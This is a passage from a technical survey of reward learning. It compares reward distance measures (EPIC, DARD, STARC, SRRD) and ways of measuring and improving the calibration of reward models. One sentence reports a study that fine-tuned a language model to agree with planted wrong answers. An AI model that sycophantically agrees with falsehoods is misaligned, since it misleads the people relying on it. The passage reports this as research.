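and the other three steps also come to 0.

The averages in step 1 run over every pair of states, including pairs that no road connects. Gleave and colleagues chose this because a step that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. They give an example of two rewards for a three-by-three grid. Both have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, so the usual test could not distinguish them, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes it worth accepting a small penalty to stay away from a cliff.

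EPIC is also fast to compute. For 25 comparisons in the moving-point task, a quick version took 17 seconds, whereas training policies with three random seeds took more than four hours.

### The regret bound

Let R be the true reward and R̂ the learned one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for R̂ has a regret of at most

16 · K · ‖R‖₂ · d / (1 − γ).

- d is the EPIC distance between R and R̂.
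- γ is the discount factor.
- ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward on the coverage distribution.
- K says how well the coverage distribution covers the steps that matter. At any time, the probability that an optimal policy for R or for R̂ takes a given step must be at most K times the probability of that step under the coverage distribution.

The proof first bounds the difference between a single policy's returns under two rewards by K/(1 − γ) times the average difference between the rewards on the coverage distribution. The regret involves two such differences, which gives a factor of 2. EPIC is half the root-mean-square difference between the corrected and rescaled rewards, which gives another factor of 2. Undoing the correction and rescaling adds a factor of at most 4.

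The bound can be very loose. With K = 10, γ = 0.95, ‖R‖₂ = 1 and d = 0.01, it is 16 × 10 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 32. If every step has a reward of +1 or −1, returns lie between −20 and 20, so regret cannot exceed 40. The bound therefore rules out only the highest fifth of possible regrets, even though a distance of 0.01 means a correlation of 0.9998. At distances above 0.0125, the bound exceeds 40 and rules out nothing.

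K = 10 is also optimistic. A uniform coverage distribution ensures only that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for a 10-by-10 board with four actions. Excluding impossible steps makes K smaller, but the guarantee no longer holds if an excluded step turns out to be possible.

The theorem establishes that regret falls to zero as the distance does, in any environment where K is finite. The converse is false. Gleave and colleagues point out that if the next state does not depend on the action, all policies have the same return, so regret is zero however far apart the rewards are. Therefore, no reward distance can give a positive lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

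### Two mazes and a mirage

The main experiment with EPIC used a simulated maze in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards by four methods, with a program that knew the true reward supplying the data:

- regression on numerical reward labels
- preference comparisons between short clips
- two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a reward and a policy together, the reward to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's and the policy to earn that reward

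They then trained new policies on each finished reward, in the original maze and in an unseen one with the wall moved. A policy from the original maze would run into the moved wall. The table gives the average true return, where values closer to zero are better. It also gives the EPIC distance for three coverage distributions, from an agent that acts at random, an expert, and an agent that keeps switching between the two. The experimenters wrote a sixth reward, Mirage, by hand to defeat the method.

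| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
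| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance corresponded to a good return in both mazes. The policies trained alongside the adversarial rewards scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. An evaluator who tested only the original policies would have accepted both rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policies took, but not for those a new policy takes while it is learning.

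The unseen maze is weaker evidence for EPIC than it may seem. Training new policies in the original maze, which is the usual test, had already separated the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones and would have led to the same prediction. EPIC gave the same separation without any training, but it ranked the two good rewards in the wrong order. Regression had the smaller distance under all three coverage distributions, yet preference learning led to higher returns in the unseen maze. Policies trained on the preference-learning reward even earned more there than policies trained on the true reward, so some of the differences in return must come from the optimiser.

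Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. That state is far from the start, on the other side of the wall. The random agent rarely reaches it, and the expert almost never does. On the expert's steps, the estimated distance between Mirage and the true reward was as small as that between the true reward and itself. The mixture sometimes gets around the wall and then wanders off, so it reaches that state, and the distance rises to 0.397.

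This doesn't contradict the theorem. A policy trained on Mirage goes to the bad state, which the expert's coverage distribution almost never includes, so K is enormous and the bound is useless. But the evaluator can't know that K is enormous without knowing where the trained policy goes, and the distance was supposed to make that unnecessary. Training a policy did reveal the problem with Mirage, with a return of −30.4, because the optimiser searches for the highest reward.

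Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of plausible steps. Poor coverage can also make good rewards look bad. When they confined the random agent to a small square away from the goal, the distance for regression rose to 0.71, which was worse than the 0.56 for one of the failed adversarial rewards. The distance for Mirage was still almost zero.

### Rewards for impossible steps

EPIC's use of impossible steps is a problem for learned rewards, which have no training data on those steps. Wulfe and colleagues note that a reward learned for a home robot will give an arbitrary value to teleporting across the room. They tested this with a reward that was correct for every possible step and random for every impossible one. In the bouncing-balls task, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, although a policy trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward.

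The effect can also reverse a ranking. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, a reward learned by regression led to an average return of 82.3, while one learned from preferences led to 32.8. Computed on steps from a random agent, the EPIC distance was 0.182 for the better reward and 0.165 for the worse one.

Wulfe and colleagues therefore proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It removes shaping with a similar formula but takes the next states from a model of the environment, so most of the steps it uses are possible or nearly so. DARD ranked the two rewards correctly, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064. These distances are close even though one return was less than half the other, so the ranking is more informative than the numbers.

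DARD assumes that the environment will behave in deployment much as it does in the model. It is also sensitive to noise when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, a problem Wulfe and colleagues found in the maze task that Gleave and colleagues had used. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues show that impossible steps can still affect DARD. In their counterexample, the agent moves through three states in a fixed cycle whatever actions it takes. Two rewards that differ only on impossible steps have a positive distance, although every policy is equally good under both.

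### How STARC works

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) starts from the theorem that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when three operations can turn one into the other. These are potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. The two rewards for the drawbridge that is down half the time differed by redistribution. The first two operations don't affect the EPIC distance, but redistribution can.

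Skalse and colleagues compute a STARC distance as follows:

1. Canonicalise each reward, which means replacing it with a standard version that shaping and redistribution do not affect. One way is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and calculate

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γ V(S′)],

where S′ is the random next state after action a, and V(s) is π's expected return from state s. The result is the expected gain from taking action a once before following π, compared with following π from the start.

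2. Normalise the result by dividing it by its size, for instance its Euclidean length. If it is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
3. Measure the distance between the two normalised rewards.

We can apply this to the running example by treating policies A, B and C as three actions at a single decision. Step 1 then amounts to subtracting the mean. The third row is a new learned reward that gives B a slightly higher value than A.

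| Reward | Returns of A, B, C | Canonicalised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10, 8, 2 | 3.33, 1.33, −4.67 | 0.57, 0.23, −0.79 |
| R2 | −10, 0, 1 | −7, 3, 4 | −0.81, 0.35, 0.47 |
| Learned | 9, 10, 2 | 2, 3, −5 | 0.32, 0.49, −0.81 |

With Euclidean lengths, the largest possible distance is 2. R1 and R2 rank the policies in opposite orders and are 1.87 apart. The learned reward is 0.36 from R1. If R1 is the true reward, optimising R2 leads to C and loses all 8 points between the best and worst policies. Optimising the learned reward leads to B and loses 2 points.

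### Soundness and completeness

A distance between two reward functions should be small if and only if it is safe to use one in place of the other. Skalse and colleagues split this requirement into two. As before, J(R, π) is the expected return of π under R. The range of R, written range(R), is the gap between the best and worst achievable returns under R.

A distance d is sound if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R and R̂ and all policies π and π̂, whenever J(R̂, π̂) ≥ J(R̂, π),

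J(R, π) − J(R, π̂) ≤ U · range(R) · d(R, R̂).

In words, moving from π to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly cannot lose much true return if the distance is small. Completeness is the reverse. There must be a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies with J(R̂, π̂) ≥ J(R̂, π) satisfies

J(R, π) − J(R, π̂) ≥ L · range(R) · d(R, R̂).

A large distance then always means that some apparent improvement does real harm. Soundness excludes false positives, and completeness excludes false negatives.

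The definitions cover all pairs of policies because optimisers often stop before they reach the optimum. In the example, a car that takes B seven times in eight and C otherwise scores 9 under the learned reward, the same as A. Under R1, this mixture scores 7.25 and A scores 10, so moving from A to the mixture loses 2.75 points, more than the 2 points lost by fully optimising the learned reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. Nobody can therefore improve much on STARC without changing the definition of regret. The theorem guarantees that U exists, but an evaluator also needs its value to interpret a measured distance. If the distance were 0.1 and U were 10 or more, the bound would rule out no possible loss, because the loss can never exceed the range.

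EPIC is not sound. Its regret bound uses the size of the true reward, ‖R‖₂, instead of the range, and the size can be huge when the range is tiny. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 points for an impossible jump from the office to the front door. For the one choice the commuter has, the first gives +1 to the motorway and −1 to the ring road, and the second does the opposite. The 1,000 points dominate the correlation, so the EPIC distance is close to zero, but optimising the second reward leads to the worst available policy under the first. EPIC's bound allows this because ‖R‖₂ is large.

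I don't think this is simply a mistake in EPIC's design. Its defenders could say that the jump might become possible one day and would then matter more than anything else.

 

EPIC is not complete either. Suppose a reward function gives points only for one particular turn, 1 if the next road is clear and 0.5 if it is busy, and a second reward function swaps the two numbers. In any one environment, policies score higher under both reward functions the earlier and more often they take that turn. The two functions therefore rank all policies the same way, but the EPIC distance between them is positive.

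### The test on random environments

To test whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They calculated the regret from optimising one reward in each pair instead of the other, and checked how closely 223 measures tracked it.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
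| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, Euclidean length | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute values | 0.873 |

Judging by the squared correlations, EPIC accounts for about 61 percent of the variation in regret, and the best of these STARC distances accounts for about 76 percent. When both used the same normalisation and final measurement, STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations. The results for EPIC's canonicalisation depended heavily on the choice of norm, and its correlation fell to 0.052 in one combination.

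The test favours STARC in one respect. It compared each distance with regret in the same environment whose dynamics STARC and DARD had used, so EPIC gained no advantage from being independent of the dynamics. The test also measured regret only for optimal policies, and its random rewards may not resemble the errors of real learning methods.

In larger environments, evaluators have to estimate STARC distances from samples, and the estimates can be far off. Skalse and colleagues estimated them for the robot arm, again with a maximum distance of 2. They got 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0. They got 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is as expected, but the estimates are too inaccurate to use in a regret bound. They are probably off because the calculation adds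 up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

### One known environment or many unknown ones

STARC is the better choice if the evaluator knows the environment in which the system will act. Skalse and colleagues do not regard its dependence on the dynamics as a serious limitation, because the evaluator can compute STARC with the dynamics of the deployment environment, and samples from that environment are enough. This works for a factory robot whose new site already exists, but not for changes that nobody has foreseen.

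In the drawbridge example, suppose one reward assigns +1 and −1 to the bridge's two positions, another assigns 0 to both, and the two are otherwise identical. While the bridge is down half the time, their STARC distance is correctly zero. If the operator starts keeping it down nine days in ten, the distance becomes positive, but an evaluator who computed it under the old schedule would have no warning of this. The EPIC distance is positive even under the old schedule. However, it is also positive for differences that never affect anyone, and its bound is too loose to certify a policy.

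An evaluator who can list several plausible environments could compute STARC in each and report the largest value. This gives a tight measure for every environment on the list, but the result depends on which environments are listed, as with worst-case regret. Skalse and colleagues also describe variants of STARC that do not use the dynamics but have weaker guarantees.

### Missing steps and the missing true reward

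Both EPIC and DARD assume that the evaluator can look up the reward of almost any step, but recorded data often contain only a few steps. A 10-by-10 board has at least 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) explain in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the usual estimate of EPIC divides by the expected number of steps, so every missing step counts as a reward of zero.

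One experiment tested how missing steps affect the correction for shaping. It used eight states and a constant reward, to which random shaping was added 1,000 times. A perfect correction would give the same value each time. The standard deviation of the corrected values was 0 with all steps present, 2.84 with about a third missing, and 7.36 with 77 percent missing, so the correction left much of the shaping in place when steps were missing.

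Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), takes its averages over states that follow one another in the data. This does not remove all of the shaping, so SRRD adds four terms to cancel the rest. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret for SRRD and report that it outperformed EPIC and DARD on sparse data in tasks ranging from gridworlds to the video game StarCraft II. Their robustness analysis assumes that few of the steps that follow the environment's dynamics are missing from the data. They left STARC out of the comparison because it requires value functions, which can take about as much computation to calculate as training a policy.

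All of these distances require the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a stand-in, such as a reward learned from a much larger set of human data. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.03 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.08 of the true one. But measuring the distance between the stand-in and the true reward also requires the true reward. If the larger data set contains a systematic error, a method that reproduces the error will score better than one that avoids it.

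Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards from different methods and placing more trust in larger clusters of similar rewards. Agreement is some evidence that a reward is right, but methods that share data or a wrong model of human choice can make the same mistake. Nyanhongo and colleagues similarly use distances to identify agents by the rewards inferred from their behaviour, which requires the inferred rewards to be consistent but not necessarily right.

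Proofs are the only setting where the true reward can stay unknown, because a theorem can cover every reward it might be. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a STARC distance to analyse how far a learned reward can be from the true reward when the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong. A designer could instead compute the distance from a particular learned reward to each reward drawn from a posterior. The resulting distribution of distances would be only as reliable as the posterior's probabilities.

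## Calibration of beliefs about the reward

Calibration is the usual test of probabilities, including those in a reward posterior. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them should happen. Researchers in reward learning use the word for three kinds of probability, and good calibration of one kind does not imply good calibration of another.

### Preferences, correctness and whole reward functions

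- A preference probability is the chance that a person prefers one answer to another. It is calibrated if people choose the first answer in 73 percent of the comparisons where the model gives it 73 percent.
- A correctness probability is the chance that an answer is right. It is calibrated if 80 percent of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right.
- A reward posterior gives probabilities to whole reward functions. The usual test uses credible sets, which are sets of rewards with a stated total probability. Over many people, the 90 percent credible set should contain the true reward 90 percent of the time.

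Confusing the first two leads to large errors. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, took a reward model that others had trained on 26 million preference pairs and used the logistic function to turn its raw scores into probabilities. The probabilities averaged about 0.90 on answers of which only 47 percent were correct. A preference model's scores are fixed only up to a constant for each prompt, so a single answer's score has no meaning as a probability.

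Preference probabilities and posteriors are easier to confuse. Suppose one commuter in ten has reward R2, the rest have R1, and a designer asks each commuter to choose between policies A and B. A commuter with R1 prefers A with probability 0.88, because A's return is two points higher, and a commuter with R2 almost never prefers A. A model with both reward functions therefore predicts that a random commuter prefers A with probability 0.9 × 0.88, or about 0.79. A model with one reward function, under which A is better by 1.34 points, also predicts 0.79. Both models are perfectly calibrated on this question, but only the first shows that one commuter in ten would lose 11 points under A.

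A model can be calibrated on every pair of answers and still misrepresent how a group disagrees. Suppose half of a group ranks three answers a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. Each pair then splits the group evenly. A model that gives all six possible rankings the same probability is calibrated on every pair, but it gives b a one in three chance of being ranked first, although nobody ranks it first. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves that calibration on full rankings implies calibration on pairs, but not the reverse. The paper also describes work by Halpern and colleagues, who train a set of reward functions so that their combined prediction matches the distribution of the annotators' preferences.

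### How to measure calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, say 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and calculates

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |mean stated probability − observed frequency|,

where the sum runs over the bins. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

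Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

Lower is better for both measures, but they can rank forecasters differently. Suppose three forecasters judge 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. Two of the forecasters sort the answers into a promising half, with 40 correct answers, and an unpromising half, with 10.

| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 for the promising half, 0.1 for the other | 0.10 | 0.17 |
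| 0.8 for the promising half, 0.2 for the other | 0 | 0.16 |

The forecaster in the first row always states the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but gives no reason to choose one answer over another. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, warn that binned measures can give good scores to a model that always gives the same forecast.

The Brier score avoids this because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

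(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only if p equals q. The second is smaller for events that are nearly certain either way, so the score also rewards forecasts that separate likely events from unlikely ones. In the middle row of the table, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.16. The log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper, but the absolute error |p − y| is not. If q is 0.7, the honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has 0.3. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but use the Brier score and the log loss to choose between methods on fixed test sets.

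An average over bins can also hide one bad bin, much as average regret can hide one bad case. The maximum calibration error is the error of the worst bin. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded a language model for agreeing with planted wrong answers, then used both measures on its confidence in its own answers. The ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.103 and the maximum error from 0.199 to 0.223. The rise in ECE could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), so "collapse" in the title overstates the result.

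Published calibration figures are hard to compare because they often refer to different events. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 5.2 percent on RewardBench, down from 26.7 percent for a baseline, after grouping scores into bad, normal and good answers. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of 2.8 percent on RM-Bench for the probability that the better of two answers gets the higher score. It first fitted two parameters on half of that benchmark, so the figure is little evidence of calibration on answers of a different kind. Researchers must also choose how to count ties. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which calibrates AI judges against human votes, leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, except in a check that counts each one as half a vote.

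### Errors that change a decision

None of these measures depends on how the probabilities are used. In the running example, A is the best policy if R2 has a probability below 1/6, C is the best above 6/7, and B is the best in between. Suppose the designer gives R2 a probability of 0.1, but R2 is the true reward for 20 percent of such commuters. The designer chooses A, which returns 6 on average, while B would return 6.4, so the error lowers the average return by 0.4. Now suppose the designer gives R2 a probability of 0.2, but the actual share is 90 percent. The designer chooses B, which returns 0.8, while C would return 1.1. This error is seven times as large but lowers the average return by only 0.3. With an actual share of 80 percent, the error would not lower it at all, because B is the best policy at both 0.2 and 0.8.

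Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, therefore define calibration by its effect on decisions. Let p̂(X) be the forecast for case X, δ a rule that turns forecasts into actions, and ℓ the loss. The forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of losses and rules if, for all of them,

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))],

where Y is the actual outcome and Ŷ is an outcome drawn from the forecast. In words, the average loss that the forecasts predict is the average loss that occurs. Zhao and colleagues prove two consequences. A decision maker whose loss is in the set does at least as well by acting on the forecasts as by using a rule designed for another loss in the set. And the decision maker knows the average loss in advance, which is useful where the outcomes come late or never.

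For example, suppose a model gives R2 a probability of 0.3 for half of a fleet's commuters and 0.7 for the other half, while the actual share is 50 percent in both halves. The ECE is 0.2, which is poor. But the designer chooses B for everyone, and the average predicted return (5.6 in one half and 2.4 in the other) is 4, the same as the actual average. For this designer, the forecasts are as good as calibrated ones. Another designer, whose best policy changes at a probability of 0.6, would treat the two halves differently even though the actual share is the same in both. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) uses a version of the definition that fits this example, since it compares forecasts with outcomes within each group of cases that lead to the same action.

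Older kinds of calibration are special cases of decision calibration. Calibration of the top prediction is enough for someone who either names the most likely answer or says "I don't know", but not for most other decisions. Full calibration requires the outcomes to match the whole predicted distribution. According to *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024), it lets a decision maker with any cost function treat the forecasts as the true probabilities and still decide optimally on average. But the data needed to certify full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by limiting the number of actions. Their method improved decisions on images of skin lesions, but *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general.

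The limit on the number of actions is a problem for reward learning because an optimiser that searches through all possible policies exceeds it, although a designer choosing among three policies would stay well within it. Zhao and colleagues also stress that their guarantee applies to averages over the population that supplied the data, and an optimiser changes that population by producing new behaviour.

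### Why a posterior over rewards is hard to check

To test a posterior, an evaluator needs many cases with a known true reward Rᵢ and human data Dᵢ. The coverage at level c is the share of cases in which the credible set contains the truth:

coverage(c) = (1/N) × number of cases with Rᵢ in the level-c credible set for Dᵢ.

The set usually consists of the most probable rewards, added in order until their total probability reaches c. Calibration is perfect when the coverage equals c at every level. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026) infers hidden costs in a similar way and estimates coverage on 4,096 test cases.

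With real people, the evaluator almost never knows Rᵢ, so the cases must come from a simulator. The simulator draws a reward from the prior and produces data with the assumed model of human choice. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) notes that credible sets from the exact posterior have the stated coverage under these conditions. A simulated check can therefore reveal errors in calculating the posterior. Such errors are common because researchers usually approximate the posterior, and *CP4SBI* (2025) warns that a poor approximation can move coverage far from the stated level.

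A simulated check cannot detect an error in the model of human choice. Suppose again that R1 and R2 start out equally likely, and that the designer assumes commuters answer correctly nine times in ten when real commuters do so only six times in ten. After an answer for R1, the designer's 90 percent credible set contains only R1, which is the true reward for 60 percent of the commuters who give that answer. The simulated coverage would still be 90 percent, because the simulated commuters answer correctly as often as the designer assumes.

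When the data cannot distinguish between rewards, as with the two drawbridge rewards, the prior alone determines whether a credible set contains the right one. The evaluator could avoid this problem by treating the two as one reward, but that is safe only until the bridge's schedule changes.

Coverage also has the base-rate problem. A learner that ignores all human data and always reports the prior's 90 percent credible set reaches 90 percent coverage if the true rewards come from that prior. An evaluator should therefore report the size of the credible sets too, or use a proper scoring rule.

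In practice, researchers check calibration on outcomes they can observe. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares Bayesian methods by the ECE and Brier score of their preference predictions. This tests the posterior's forecasts about new comparisons of the same kind, but as the example with A and B showed, those forecasts can be good even when the posterior is wrong. A check on regret relates more directly to the decision. Brown and Niekum did such a check by counting how often their 95 percent bound held, but they needed simulated demonstrators with known rewards.

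### Ensembles and Bayesian last layers

For large reward models, an exact posterior is out of reach. The usual substitute is an ensemble, which consists of several reward models trained from different random starting points. Their mean is the estimate and their standard deviation the uncertainty. A cheaper alternative, the Bayesian last layer, keeps the language model fixed and puts a posterior only on the weights of the final step, which turns the model's features z into a reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) calculates the uncertainty of an answer as

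u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = λI + Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and the rejected answer in each training comparison, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Each comparison reduces the uncertainty about the features in which its two answers differ. Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and the data contain 99 comparisons in which the answers differ by one unit of the first feature and not at all in the second. One unit of the first feature then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and one unit of the second still has 1. A feature missing from z adds no uncertainty at all.

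Ensembles can show large uncertainty where there is none. Suppose three models give two answers the rewards 1 and 0, 6 and 5, and −4 and −5. In all three, the first answer scores one point higher, which means a preference probability of 73 percent. But the standard deviation of each answer's reward is 5. If the evaluator lets each reward vary separately by one standard deviation either way, the preference probability could range from almost 0 to almost 1. This spread comes entirely from the constant added to each model's rewards, which comparisons cannot determine. *RewardUQ* removes the spread by adding a term to the training loss that keeps each model's rewards centred on zero, and notes that people often overlook this step.

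The same paper compares a Bayesian last layer, two kinds of ensemble, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a single model to imitate an ensemble. The methods were trained mainly on about 62,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench. In the calibration tests, which used language models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an ECE below 0.1. No method was best throughout, and the size and previous training of the underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method. The paper also checks the upper and lower bounds on each preference probability, which had an error below 0.01. This measure penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every comparison would have no error. To compensate, the paper also scores how often the models are confident and right. It leaves open whether the uncertainty estimates help in training a policy.

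The way human preferences are recorded also affects calibration. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that standard training gives the same label to a preference held with 51 percent confidence and one held with 99 percent. They recommend keeping the stated confidence and training with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. The standard log loss is already a proper scoring rule, so the problem seems to be the rounded labels rather than the loss. Long training on all-or-nothing labels can make calibration worse still. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that the ECE of image classifiers and a fine-tuned language model was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved.

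### Pessimism needs a calibrated posterior

Hahami and colleagues also analyse what an optimiser should do with an uncertain reward. Several existing methods are pessimistic, meaning that they lower the reward of answers about which the reward model is unsure. In their analysis, an adversary may replace the posterior with a worse distribution but pays a penalty for moving away from it. The reward that results is

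r̃ = −τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where the expectation is over the posterior and τ is the price of moving. As τ grows, the adversary can do less and r̃ approaches the mean. As τ shrinks to zero, r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward. If the posterior is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula simplifies to μ − σ²/(2τ), which is a common rule for ensembles.

The formula selects each of the three policies in turn when it is applied to the returns in the running example with a probability of 0.1 for R2.

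| τ | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 1.9 | A |
| 10 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 1.9 | B |
| 0.5 | −8.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 | C |

The choice thus moves from the policy with the highest mean to the maximin policy. Hahami and colleagues suggest setting τ to the strength of the penalty that already keeps a language model close to its original behaviour during training. They concede that τ and the penalty strength have different roles and need not be equal.

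This caution does not help if the posterior is overconfident. If the designer gives R2 a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, then at τ = 10 the values are 9.4 for A and 7.9 for B, and the pessimistic designer chooses A after all. The simplified rule can also fail. At τ = 0.5 and a probability of 0.1, it gives A a value of −28, although A never returns less than −10. Small ensembles add to the problem, because with five models the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71 percent. The analysis is purely theoretical, so it remains unclear whether the suggested τ works in practice.

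### Scores for unfinished solutions

Calibration is easier to test when the probabilities concern correctness, because an answer key supplies the outcomes. Park and colleagues studied process reward models, which score a language model's solution step by step. One can read each score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer from that step. To estimate that probability, they had the language model finish each partial solution many times and counted the correct answers.

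The raw scores were far too high, especially for weak language models and hard problems. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, one model's ECE was 0.51. A process reward model's score does not account for which model will finish the solution, and a weaker solver is less likely to succeed from the same step. Park and colleagues therefore retrained the last layer separately to predict quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10 percent and 50 percent quantiles, and the ECE fell to 0.07. One of their best results was an ECE of 0.004 after retraining for the smallest model on AIME, but that model solves only 0.4 percent of these problems, so a constant forecast near zero would presumably have done about as well.

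Choosing the best of several solutions requires only the right order, so calibration makes no difference there. It matters for deciding how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching at least one success with probability C takes

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

attempts. For C = 0.99, this is 2 attempts if p is 0.9 and 44 if p is 0.1. If the score is 0.9 and the truth is 0.1, the system stops after two attempts with a 19 percent chance of success. The table shows what happened when Park and colleagues used this formula, with a maximum of 64 attempts and the 10 percent quantile as a cautious estimate of p.

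| Language model and test | Accuracy, always 64 attempts | Accuracy, raw scores | Accuracy, retrained scores | Attempts used, retrained scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH500 | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH500 | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, AIME | 26.7% | 14.3% | 18.0% | 96% |

With the raw scores, the system made little more than one attempt per problem and gained almost nothing over a single attempt. The retrained scores kept most of the accuracy on MATH500. On AIME, they saved hardly any attempts, and accuracy was well below the accuracy with the fixed budget. Some of that gap may be due to chance, since there were only 60 problems.

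*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) trains an ensemble on 80 percent of the data and uses the rest to fit a network that combines the ensemble's scores into a probability. On problems that involve images, its Brier score (lower is better) averaged 0.123 over four benchmarks, against 0.167 for Park and colleagues' earlier quantile method. Simple corrections that rescale all the scores in the same way mostly did worse than both.

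### From a better reward to a better policy

If calibration matters for safe behaviour, training on a calibrated reward should produce a better policy than training on a miscalibrated one. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two software engineering reward models that estimate whether an agent's attempt has fixed a bug. When used to pick the best of several attempts, the models raised the success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But when the researchers trained agents on them, one agent improved steadily and the other's training collapsed. The reward model used in the collapsed run had about three times the ECE of the other.

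It was also worse at telling good attempts from bad ones. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random successful attempt scores higher than a random failed one, was lower by 0.095. The experiment therefore does not show whether poor calibration or poor discrimination caused the collapse. Shum and colleagues' final comparison has the same limitation. Agents trained on their finished reward model solved 20.4 percent of the tasks in one benchmark and 31.3 percent in another, while those trained on a model with poorer calibration and a lower AUC solved 12.0 and 15.0 percent. One could separate the two causes by calibrating the poorer model's scores without changing their order, which would leave the AUC unchanged, and then training agents on the rescaled scores.

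Their data show that calibration can change a great deal while the success rate of selection hardly changes. When the reward model's training data had two successful attempts for every failed one, its ECE on one agent's attempts was 0.121, and picking the attempt it scored highest out of 32 solved 71.0 percent of the tasks. With one successful attempt for every eight failed ones, the ECE was 0.541, but the success rate was still 70.6 percent. The finished model, SWE-RM, had an ECE of 0.047 and a success rate of 74.6 percent.

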